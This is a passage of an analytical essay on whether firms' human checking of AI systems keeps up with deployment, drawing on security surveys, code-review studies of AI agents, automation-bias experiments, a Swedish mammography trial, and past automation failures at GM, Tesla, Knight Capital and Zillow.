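Studying only breached organizations could bias the results in either direction. Poor controls make a breach more likely, so the sample may have worse controls than average. But an organization has to detect a breach before it can report one, so the sample may also overrepresent those that monitor well. Ponemon thinks its sample leans toward organizations with more mature security programs. The breaches in its sample are also mostly serious, unlike many of the attacks in the UK survey, where even an unopened phishing email can count.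 The median business in that survey put the cost of its most disruptive attack at £0.

IBM sells products for controlling access, encrypting data and automating security, which are among the remedies its report favors. This is a reason to doubt IBM's conclusions about what would have reduced the cost of a breach. It doesn't explain why controls fell between the two editions, since IBM sponsored both and had the same products to sell in 2025.

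### More assessment and less control

By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that the share of organizations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37 percent in the 2025 survey to 64 percent in the 2026 survey. In the 2026 survey, 40 percent of organizations reviewed their tools periodically, 24 percent assessed them only once, and about a third had no process.

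The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 people in 92 countries in August and September 2025. They included 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives, along with academics and people from government and civil society. Security associations helped with the survey, and the consultancy Accenture, which sells security services, worked on the report. Because respondents were willing to answer a long questionnaire on cyber security, they probably work at organizations that take it seriously, whereas the UK survey reached many small firms that don't.

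So one possible explanation for the conflict with IBM's figures is that well-run organizations improved while breached ones got worse. But the figures may be compatible even within one organization, because a firm can have a process for assessing AI tools without requiring approval for every deployment. The insurer might assess each vendor's chatbot carefully and then let any department use it for anything. Its security chief could truthfully tell the Forum that the firm assesses AI tools and tell Ponemon that it doesn't require approval for deployments.

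Counting firms that have a review process also hides how much AI each one deploys. Suppose there are 100 firms with ten uses of AI each, and 37 of them have a review process that covers eight of their ten uses. A year later, 64 firms have a process, but every firm has 40 uses and each process covers only 12. Although more firms have a process, the share of uses reviewed has fallen from 30 to 19 percent, and unreviewed uses have more than quadrupled, from 704 to 3,232. The 37 and 64 percent come from the Forum, but the numbers of uses are invented. They are consistent with the Forum's data.

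In this example, firms are working harder on control but still falling further behind. The optimistic reading is that firms start with reviews and widen coverage later, which is consistent with the growing number of policies in development in IBM's data. Neither survey shows which reading is correct, because neither counts AI uses.

### Following the same firms

The Forum's and IBM's trends both compare different organizations in different years. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) avoids this by going back to the same medium and large businesses and larger charities. Its 2025 round covered 521 businesses, 292 of which had taken part before. DSIT found that growth in yearly snapshots doesn't mean firms add controls and keep them. When it compared two interviews with the same organizations, it found gains of 31 percent and losses of 20 percent in adherence to at least one main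 security standard. Yearly snapshots show only the net change, because firms that add a control offset firms that let one lapse.

Organizations whose incidents had real consequences were more likely to improve afterwards, while those with minor incidents showed no clear change. DSIT calls this a generally reactive approach. If firms treat AI the same way, controls will lag behind deployment until something bad happens, and the insurer's backlog could grow for years before anyone acts. The study isn't about AI, though, and some firms also ran extra checks after highly publicized attacks on other companies.

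### Model inventories in banks

Bank supervisors can get much better data. In 2011, US supervisors told banks to keep an inventory of the models they use, such as those that score credit risk. The inventory was to include each model's purpose, the people responsible for it, and the dates of completed and planned validation. An inventory like that counts uses instead of firms. An examiner could use it to work out what share of a bank's models were overdue for validation and whether that share was growing.

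Model inventories miss some of the newest uses of AI. The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score but arguably not a chatbot that summarizes letters. Shadow AI, which staff use without the firm's approval, won't be listed either. A validation date is weak evidence that anyone checks the daily output, and a bank with a complete inventory may be better at keeping records than at catching errors.

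Still, examiners can ask for the evidence behind an entry in a bank's inventory, which telephone interviewers can't. The inventories are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the share of AI uses that have an owner or were validated on time. Supervisors could publish totals without naming any bank, such as the number of AI uses and those two shares. Two years of these figures would show better than any of the surveys above whether monitoring is keeping up with deployment, although only for an industry used to being examined.

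### What a decisive survey would ask

A better survey would sample firms as the UK government does, interview them repeatedly as the longitudinal study does, and use the bank inventory's unit of counting. The interviewer would ask each firm to list its uses of AI, then ask about one chosen at random so that the respondent doesn't choose the firm's best-run project. DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey*, on how businesses secure the AI they deploy, shows that a government can devote a whole questionnaire to the subject.

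| Question about the chosen use | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible if it goes wrong? | Whether it has an owner |
| What can it send, change or pay for before a person looks? | How much authority it has |
| How many of last month's outputs did someone check, and how many were wrong? | Whether anyone monitors it |
| When did someone last stop it or reverse something it did? | Whether the stop works in practice |
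| What could it do a year ago that it can't now, or the reverse? | Whether its powers are growing |

"Don't know" would be one of the most informative answers. For a subset of firms, the interviewer should ask to see the log or the record of last month's checks, because a respondent can honestly believe that a lapsed control is still in place. A separate, anonymous survey of employees at the same firms would help find uses missing from the list.

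The survey would also have to separate firms that lack the capacity to check their AI uses from firms that choose not to. It could ask how many uses are waiting for review, and what happened the last time the reviewers asked for more staff or time. A long queue for a fully staffed team suggests that the firm lacks capacity. A firm that has no queue because it has no reviewers, or that turned down a cheap request from its reviewers, has more likely decided that checking isn't worth the money.

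A survey would need only about 390 firms using AI in each round to have a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent in the share of AI uses with an owner, a log and a working way to stop them. This assumes simple random samples and one use per firm. Ipsos probably surveyed more firms using AI than that in 2025.

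## Trials and measurements of human checking

A survey can show whether a firm requires someone to review its AI's work, but not whether the reviewer catches the mistakes. Measuring that requires detailed records of reviews, or experiments in which researchers already know the right answers. Software development has the best records, because programmers log almost everything they do to shared code.

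### More code and longer queues

A programmer who wants to change shared code usually opens a pull request, where colleagues can comment on the change, ask for corrections or approve it. By June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to GitHub figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The paper also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for analyzing developers' work. Faros compared the period when each organization used AI least with the period when it used AI most, and found that the median time in review rose by 441.5 percent. With that increase, a two-hour review would take almost 11 hours, though most of that time could be waiting.

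Faros also found a 31.3 percent increase in pull requests merged (added to the shared code) without any review. Faros AI's earlier *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* linked AI assistants to 98 percent more merged pull requests. If merges nearly doubled in the later data too, a 31.3 percent rise in the number of unreviewed merges would mean that their share of all merges fell by about a third. If the 31.3 percent is instead a rise in that share, the number of unreviewed merges grew to about 2.6 times its earlier level. The comparison also has no control group, so other changes at these organizations could have contributed.

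CircleCI sells software that builds and tests code automatically. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in its newsletter Confident Commit, summarizes 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Builds were failing less often than at the start of the year, and teams were fixing them sooner. But since the first quarter, activity had grown by 40 percent on separate working copies of the code and by only 17 percent on the main copy. The article explains the effect of unfinished work with Little's Law, under which the average time a job takes equals the number of jobs in progress divided by the number finished per week. A team with 20 changes in progress that finishes 10 a week takes two weeks per change. If AI raises the number in progress to 40 and the team still finishes 10 a week, each change takes four weeks.

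These delays are fairly safe because the unchecked code hasn't reached anyone yet. Some projects have also limited the pull requests they accept for review. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for. Other projects turn pull requests off, so later studies that sample new pull requests may miss some of the most overloaded reviewers.

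Firms can also add capacity. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports Spotify's own account of how it more than doubled its monthly merged changes and then reworked its testing, its monitoring of live software and its ability to undo changes.

### Are reviewers paying less attention?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects during 2025. They split each person's reviews into an early and a late half.

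| | Early reviews | Late reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median hours from opening to review | 3.9 | 13.5 |

Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who keep seeing good work stop looking closely. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as carefully.

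That argument relies too much on comments. Reviewers comment mainly when they find a problem, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if they read it just as carefully. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, finds that approval still rises with experience after adjusting for the size of the change. It also reports a median comment length of 11 words, which makes comments weak evidence of how hard a reviewer was thinking. At the commercial firms that Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers of agents' code wrote more comments and sent more of it back.

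Other data suggest that oversight has grown. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but only about 14 percent had none by early 2026, much the same as for code written by people. Both findings could be true, because Yu and colleagues looked only at reviews that took place, and mostly in earlier months. The increase in coverage is also large enough to outweigh some loss of attention. If the share of agents' work that is reviewed rises from 50 to 86 percent, reviewers could catch a 40 percent smaller share of the errors in what they read and still catch slightly more errors overall.

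But some of those reviews aren't independent. In 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5 percent for human work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The same problem would arise if the insurer's claims handlers signed off on summaries they had requested themselves.

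### Defects and failed releases

Longer queues and quick approvals matter less if the code is good. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared how 518 open-source projects changed after adopting coding agents, mostly in mid-2025, with how similar non-adopters changed.

| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI tool | Already used AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
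| Lines of code added per month | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from code-scanning software | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity (how hard the code is to follow) | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already used AI assistants ended up with more complex code and no lasting gain in speed after they adopted agents. This result is uncertain, because their complexity was already elevated two months before adoption and the rise in their warnings could be chance. Warnings and complexity make later changes slower and riskier, but they aren't failures, and a user may never notice them.

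*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) found the opposite for flaws in the overall structure of code. In 151 Java projects, adopting agents was associated with 6.7 percent fewer such flaws for a given amount of code. But this density can fall even when the number of flaws rises. For example, if a project's code grows by 20 percent and its flaws by 12 percent, the density falls by 6.7 percent.

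How a project sets up its agents may matter as much as whether it uses them. Some teams store files of instructions for the agents, such as coding standards, alongside the code. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalyzed the same projects and found that, where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53 percent without such files and by 27 percent with them. Both groups sped up. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues caution that careful teams may be the ones that write instructions, and that their code would have been cleaner anyway. In a separate sample of company projects, teams never modified 73.8 percent of the instruction files after adding them.

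The closest measure of what reaches users comes from DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, which sells AI coding tools. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. It measures instability as the share of releases that need an immediate fix and the share that are unplanned repairs after an incident. In 2024, DORA linked a 25 percent increase in AI adoption to 7.2 percent more instability and 1.5 percent less throughput, the volume of changes that reach live software. By 2025, heavier AI users reported more throughput but still reported more instability.

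Instability is a share of changes, so the number of failures also depends on how many changes a team releases. If a team releases 20 percent more changes and the share that fail rises from 5 to 6 percent, its failures rise by 44 percent. DORA also checked whether AI made failures less damaging, perhaps because teams could repair them faster, and found no evidence that it did.

DORA describes its results as comparisons between people, not proven effects. Its adoption score combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it and how much they trust its output. Heavier adopters therefore include people who may check less because they trust AI more, and the instability could come partly from that trust. Heavier adopters also reported better code, which fits with individual changes improving while the testing and release process can't keep up.

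DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time developers spend reviewing generated code the "verification tax" and predicts that it will contribute to an early dip in productivity. This reviewing time could persist after the dip. In a survey by the software vendor Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

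### How often people accept wrong advice

Experiments can show how many errors reviewers missed, which public code records can't because nobody knows how many there were. These experiments usually test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. The AI was an image system, not a language model. The experts' revisions crossed a 25 percent threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. The revision corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure did not change the rate, but the experts' final estimates were less accurate under it.

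The 7 percent is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. A firm needs to know what share of the AI's errors got past the experts. If the AI had been wrong in 140 of the assessments, for example, that share would be 27 percent (38 of 140).

People also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The automation bias rate was 9.0 percent at West Point and 3.9 percent among the public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. An AI that checks other AIs would add little if staff dismissed its warnings the same way.

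Both experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The insurer's payment approver starts from the agent's figure without first working out the right amount. People probably accept errors more easily when they have no answer of their own to defend, so these rates may overstate how well office reviewers catch errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Software designers could easily act on the first finding. If approving a claims summary takes one click and rejecting it takes a form, the insurer's reviewers must do extra work for every error they find.

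Expertise seems to reduce automation bias, although the evidence doesn't separate its effect from that of motivation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found bias recruited workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. An overloaded expert with a daily quota may behave more like those workers than like an expert in an unhurried study.

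None of these experiments had people spend weeks reviewing an agent's work that contained rare, plausible-looking errors. They are better evidence of what impairs checking than of how many errors an office reviewer would catch.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can reduce the work of checking without making the checking worse comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their scans read in one of two ways.

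In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, the rule given in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear scan and the next screening.

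| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The article also cites an interim analysis, which found that radiologists did 44 percent less screen reading with AI.

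Most of the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent comes from the additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, as in the control group, its share would still have been 78.4 percent. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so some of the extra ones would probably have surfaced after the two years, and some might never have done harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit.

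The 12 percent drop in interval cancers could be chance, since the data fit anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. But the trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 percent worse by this measure. False alarms were about as common with AI as without it. In the interim results described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists called back 22 women per 1,000 with AI and 20 without, and found about one more cancer per 1,000 with AI.

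### What the trial had that an office lacks

In the Swedish program, the AI sorted the scans by risk, and the radiologists spent their second readings on the scans where these were most likely to matter. This resembles the insurer's practice of reviewing its most dangerous uses first. Several conditions made the AI's sorting trustworthy.

| | Swedish screening | An agent handling insurance claims |
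|---|---|---|
| Task | Score one kind of image for one disease | Read letters, make decisions, send replies, change records |
| Finding out about errors | Missed cancers usually surface, and researchers counted them | A customer who wrongly gets nothing may never complain |
| Human review | At least one radiologist reads every scan | Perhaps a sample, perhaps nobody |
| Volume | Depends on how many women attend | Grows whenever the firm gives the agent more work |
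| The AI itself | One system | Changes with each update of the model, prompt or permissions |

Researchers also introduced the AI in stages. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI on the earlier scans of 429 women already known to have developed interval cancers. During the trial, the researchers checked safety after the first 80,033 women. The final results came almost five years after the first woman joined, and few firms would wait that long for a claims agent.

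The AI needed monitoring even under these conditions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that British hospitals ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 live cases without letting it affect care, and that the scans differed enough from the earlier test data that the system's threshold needed resetting. The Swedish trial covered one country, one type of scanner and fairly experienced radiologists. Its lead author, Kristina Lång, called for continuous monitoring wherever hospitals adopt the technology.

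Some office work comes close to these conditions. Matching invoices to orders is a narrow task, and suppliers complain when they aren't paid. Where outcomes are harder to see, a firm can run a trial to measure them. The insurer could randomly assign claims either to two human handlers or to one handler with an AI that flags risky cases. A senior handler would then recheck both groups without knowing which was which. The insurer would need about 2,300 claims in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise in serious missed errors from 1 to 2 percent. This would take months rather than years, but a large change to the AI would require a new trial.

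An agent that handles a whole claim is harder to test because it can fail in ways nobody thought to check for. Testing against known outcomes also requires someone to know the right answer, and two competent handlers may disagree about a disputed claim.

### When AI adds checking capacity

The hours a firm needs for checking equal the number of items multiplied by the time people spend on each. In Sweden, the AI didn't affect the number of scans, and reading work fell to 56 percent of its previous level, so radiologists gained time. If the program had used that time to screen 79 percent more women, the radiologists would have been as busy as before.

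In software, AI mostly increased the number of items to check. Spotify's merged changes more than doubled, so total human review time would grow unless the time per change fell by more than half. Similarly, if an insurer's AI triples the number of letters it sends and halves the time each check takes, the insurer needs 50 percent more reviewing hours. AI therefore adds monitoring capacity only when it cuts the time per check by a larger factor than it increases the number of checks.

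This only works if reviewers still catch as many errors in less time. The insurer could test that by planting known errors in its claims summaries and removing any that reviewers miss before those errors affect a decision. A small number of planted errors would give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. If they catch 120 of 200, it is probably between 53 and 67 percent, which is precise enough for the insurer to notice a large drop after it speeds up its reviews.

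## Automation failures before generative AI

Histories of older automation can show what happens when a firm automates a process and only later learns whether it can run and check the machines. Trials of human review are too short for this, since they usually last weeks or months. People often cite four cases as warnings about automating too early: General Motors' robot plants of the 1980s, Tesla's Model 3 line, Knight Capital's trading accident and Zillow's house buying. A case supports that warning only if the firm would have avoided most of the loss by automating more slowly or by building its checks first. A bad strategy, an ordinary software error or a turn in the market could have caused the same loss at any pace.

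### General Motors and its joint venture with Toyota

In the early 1980s General Motors (GM) set out to beat Japanese carmakers with technology. It used robots for much of the welding and painting and some of the assembly, and driverless carts to carry parts. The showcase was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. GM introduced the robots, the carts, the software that ran them and new car models there at about the same time.

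GM's plants relied mainly on inspectors and repair crews at the end of the line, and managers hated to stop the line. A misadjusted robot could therefore repeat one mistake on many cars before anyone dealt with it. At Hamtramck, software faults halted production for hours, and a year after it opened, the plant was building only about half as many cars an hour as GM had planned. GM spent tens of billions of dollars on plants and equipment during the 1980s, while its share of the US car market fell from about 45 to about 35 percent. GM cut back its spending plans late in the decade and slowly adopted Toyota's methods.

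GM had been able to study Toyota's methods up close since 1984, when the two companies reopened a GM plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI. Toyota ran the plant with many of its old workers, the same union and fairly modest automation. Any worker who saw a problem could stop the line by pulling a cord. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) compared NUMMI with a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and a Toyota plant in Japan.

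| | GM Framingham | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to assemble a car | 31 | 19 | 16 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 135 | 45 | 45 |
| Stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 days | 2 hours |

These figures are weaker evidence against robots than they appear, because Framingham was an old, conventional plant and not one of GM's robot showcases. The table shows that Toyota managed people and parts better than GM did. The same book's survey of assembly plants around the world is better evidence on robots. Automation explained only about a third of the differences in productivity. One European plant had automated 48 percent of its assembly steps and still needed 70 percent more labor than the most efficient plant, which had automated 34 percent. Womack, Jones and Roos thought that badly organized high-tech plants added about one technician for every assembly worker they saved.

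Bad strategy explains much of GM's decline. Its cars looked too much alike and its labor relations were poor, so it would probably have lost customers even without robots, and its market share is a bad measure of the harm the robots did. NUMMI's task was also easier because it began with one car based on a proven Toyota design. The slow start at Hamtramck is better evidence because it concerns the machinery itself, although new plants building new models often start slowly. Premature automation seems a fair description of Hamtramck, but not of GM as a whole.

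### Tesla's Model 3 line

NUMMI closed in 2010, and Tesla bought the building. When Tesla began making the Model 3 there in 2017, it planned to automate far more of the work than carmakers usually do. Hundreds of robotic lifters would bring parts to the main assembly line, and a network of conveyors would move material around the plant. Tesla also automated most of its battery production in Nevada.

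Tesla wanted to reach 5,000 cars a week quickly. Fortune (2018) reports that Tesla built only 2,425 Model 3s in the last quarter of 2017. By the end of March 2018 it had reached 2,020 in a week, short of its target of 2,500.

Tesla caught failures mainly through output. A stalled line produces no cars, so managers learned of most failures within hours. Tesla also tested every finished car. For months the slowest part of the process was the line that made battery modules. Tesla scrapped the conveyor network, which didn't work. On the *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, described a robot with a vision system that was supposed to lay a fiberglass mat on top of each battery pack. Machines are bad at picking up fluff, and the robot kept dropping the mat or putting it in the wrong place, which stopped the line. Tesla then tested a car without the mat, found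 the cabin no noisier, and realized it didn't need the part.

The cost is hard to isolate. Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla's record setting $710 million loss manages to beat analyst expectations* that the company had its worst quarter yet at the start of 2018. But Tesla (2019) reported that it lost almost as much, $702 million, in the first quarter of 2019, when the Model 3's gross margin had recovered to about 20 percent. The size of the 2018 loss is therefore weak evidence of what the robots cost. The margin is better evidence, because it was slightly negative in early 2018 as a result of much of the factory's capacity standing idle.

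In its letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly". In what it called a temporary change, it returned parts of the battery module line, some material handling and two steps of final assembly to people, some working with simpler machines. When the robotic lifters kept breaking down, Tesla built another assembly line laid out like the one for its older models. By July it was repeatedly making about 5,000 Model 3s a week. In its next letter, Tesla (2018) reported that cost and quality were roughly the same on the simpler line as on the automated one, and that final assembly, excluding parts, accounted for about 3 percent of the cost of a Model 3. Even if robots had made final assembly free, Tesla would have saved only that 3 percent, while robot failures delayed production of the whole car.

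The car's design is a rival explanation for the delay. Musk said Tesla could have made the Model 3 much easier to build. Its engineers, for instance, gave every battery pack an opening for a front motor, then covered it with a plate in cars without that motor. *Fortune* also attributes the delay partly to too much new technology. Much of the automation worked. Robots did almost all the body welding, and one fully automated section of battery production was already running fast enough for 3,000 cars a week.

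Tesla's own diagnosis holds up, but only for a handful of tasks. Tesla automated some of them before anyone asked whether they were suited to a machine, and at least one before anyone asked whether the car needed it. Musk also said that the engineers who kept the mat robot running cost far more than paying people to place the mats. Womack, Jones and Roos had observed much the same thing in the 1980s.

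### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges at high speed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described how the router failed in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

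The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new trading program on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Until 2005, Power Peg included a counter that stopped it when an order was complete. Knight then moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.

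Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no procedure required a colleague to check. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in about 4 million trades.

Knight had several controls that might have prevented this or cut it short.

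| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | They came before the router, where the fault was |
| A limit on the price of each order | It didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, such as these 212 |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades collected | No software enforced it |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged in heavy trading |
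| 97 automatic emails, sent before the market opened, that mentioned Power Peg | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't tell where they came from. They had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians tried to repair it while it kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and the flag then switched on Power Peg there too.

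Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million getting rid of them, or some $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed the $2 million limit in under a second. If software had enforced that limit, the loss might have been in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Knight's orders also led some other investors to trade at worse prices and some at better ones.

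Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). It also agreed to have an independent consultant review how it installed code, controlled its routers, enforced its capital limits and responded to incidents. By then it had merged with another trading firm.

The trouble started with an ordinary software error, when the installation of new code missed one of eight servers. The error cost $460 million because the router could do enormous damage in a minute and the firm relied on people watching a slow monitoring screen to stop it. "Premature automation" doesn't describe the failure well, since Knight had used automated routing for years and installed the code in stages, which is normally the careful way to do it. A slower rollout wouldn't have exposed the missed server if the flagged orders started arriving only on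 August 1.

Knight would probably have appeared to have good controls on a questionnaire. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and its chief executive signed a certificate about them in March 2012. But nobody had asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The insurer could have the same problem if its written policy capped the finance agent's payments at $50,000 a day but its payment software didn't enforce the cap.

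### Zillow's house buying

The property website Zillow started buying houses in 2018, planning to renovate them lightly and resell them within a few months. Its algorithms estimated what a house was worth and what it would sell for later. At first a pricing expert adjusted each estimate before Zillow made an offer. In February 2021 Zillow began using the unadjusted estimate as an initial offer in some markets.

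Much of what outsiders know about the next few months comes from a shareholder lawsuit. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarizes the plaintiffs' claims, which are allegations, not findings. Zillow had a target of 5,000 houses a month and was behind its competitors. Under Project Ketchup, managers allegedly raised offers an average of 4 to 8 percent above what the algorithm and the pricing analysts recommended. According to the court's later *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032.

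As a public check, Zillow had told investors that it would stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each house. It made 5.8 percent in the second quarter, and on its November earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) said it expected to lose 5 to 7 percent in the fourth. The forecasts had missed in both directions. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) quotes Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, calling the error rate "far more volatile than we thought possible". Renovations had also fallen behind. Zillow blamed shortages of labor and materials and its own overestimate of how fast it could grow, but according to the lawsuit, contractors were refusing jobs because Zillow had cut their pay.

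Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, about $31,000 for each one it had bought that quarter. It expected up to $265 million more in losses on houses and laid off a quarter of its staff. Barton said Zillow could have adjusted the models and carried on, but he closed the business, saying it would be naive to expect no more surprises. In October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay investors $212.5 million to settle a lawsuit, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

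Zillow blamed the failure partly on a change in the market. The pandemic had first frozen house sales and then pushed prices up at a record rate. In the autumn of 2021 prices kept rising, but more slowly, and a business that depends on forecasting prices should be able to survive that.

The managers' decisions look at least as important. Between the second and fourth quarters, Zillow's result per house was set to swing by about 11 to 13 percentage points. If managers added 4 to 8 percent to the offers, that alone could account for 30 to 75 percent of the swing. This estimate is crude because higher offers also changed who sold to Zillow. A correction may have seemed sensible in June, since the algorithm had been underestimating price rises, according to the lawsuit itself. Zillow argued that it had claimed only "progress" on its pricing models and that its forecasting troubles were already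 public, according to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026). If the settlement goes through, the dispute will end without a trial.

Zillow's home-buying business may have been a bad idea no matter how fast it expanded. Only about a tenth of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. Suppose the algorithm is right on average, but half its offers are $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. If only the owners with high offers accept, Zillow overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. Opendoor, a competitor, continued after Zillow quit and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022.

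Pace still mattered more directly here than in the other cases, because a firm that overpays for each house loses roughly in proportion to the number it buys. Resale took three to six months, so Zillow could buy thousands of houses before it knew whether June's offers had been too high. But if the lawsuit is right, people overrode the algorithm to buy faster, so I would blame managers' haste more than automation.

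### How organizations get used to warning signs

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines how capable people come to accept warning signs. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. The design allowed for no such damage, but the shuttle kept returning safely. Each time, the engineers analyzed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and that judgment became the starting point for the next one. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually treat a departure from their own standards as normal because nothing bad has followed. She found that the engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Formally, the seal damage was an accepted risk with owners and regular reviews.

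The nearest parallel is Zillow's profit in the second quarter of 2021. The gain of 5.8 percent looked like good news, but it was almost three times the limit Zillow had set itself, so it was as much a forecasting failure as a loss of the same size. In September, Zillow's chief operating officer told investors that much of the gain came from rising house prices and that some of the improvement would last.

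Knight is an imperfect example of normalizing warnings, because people have to see a warning before they can explain it away, and Knight's staff mostly didn't read the emails. An earlier accident at the firm is a closer example. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

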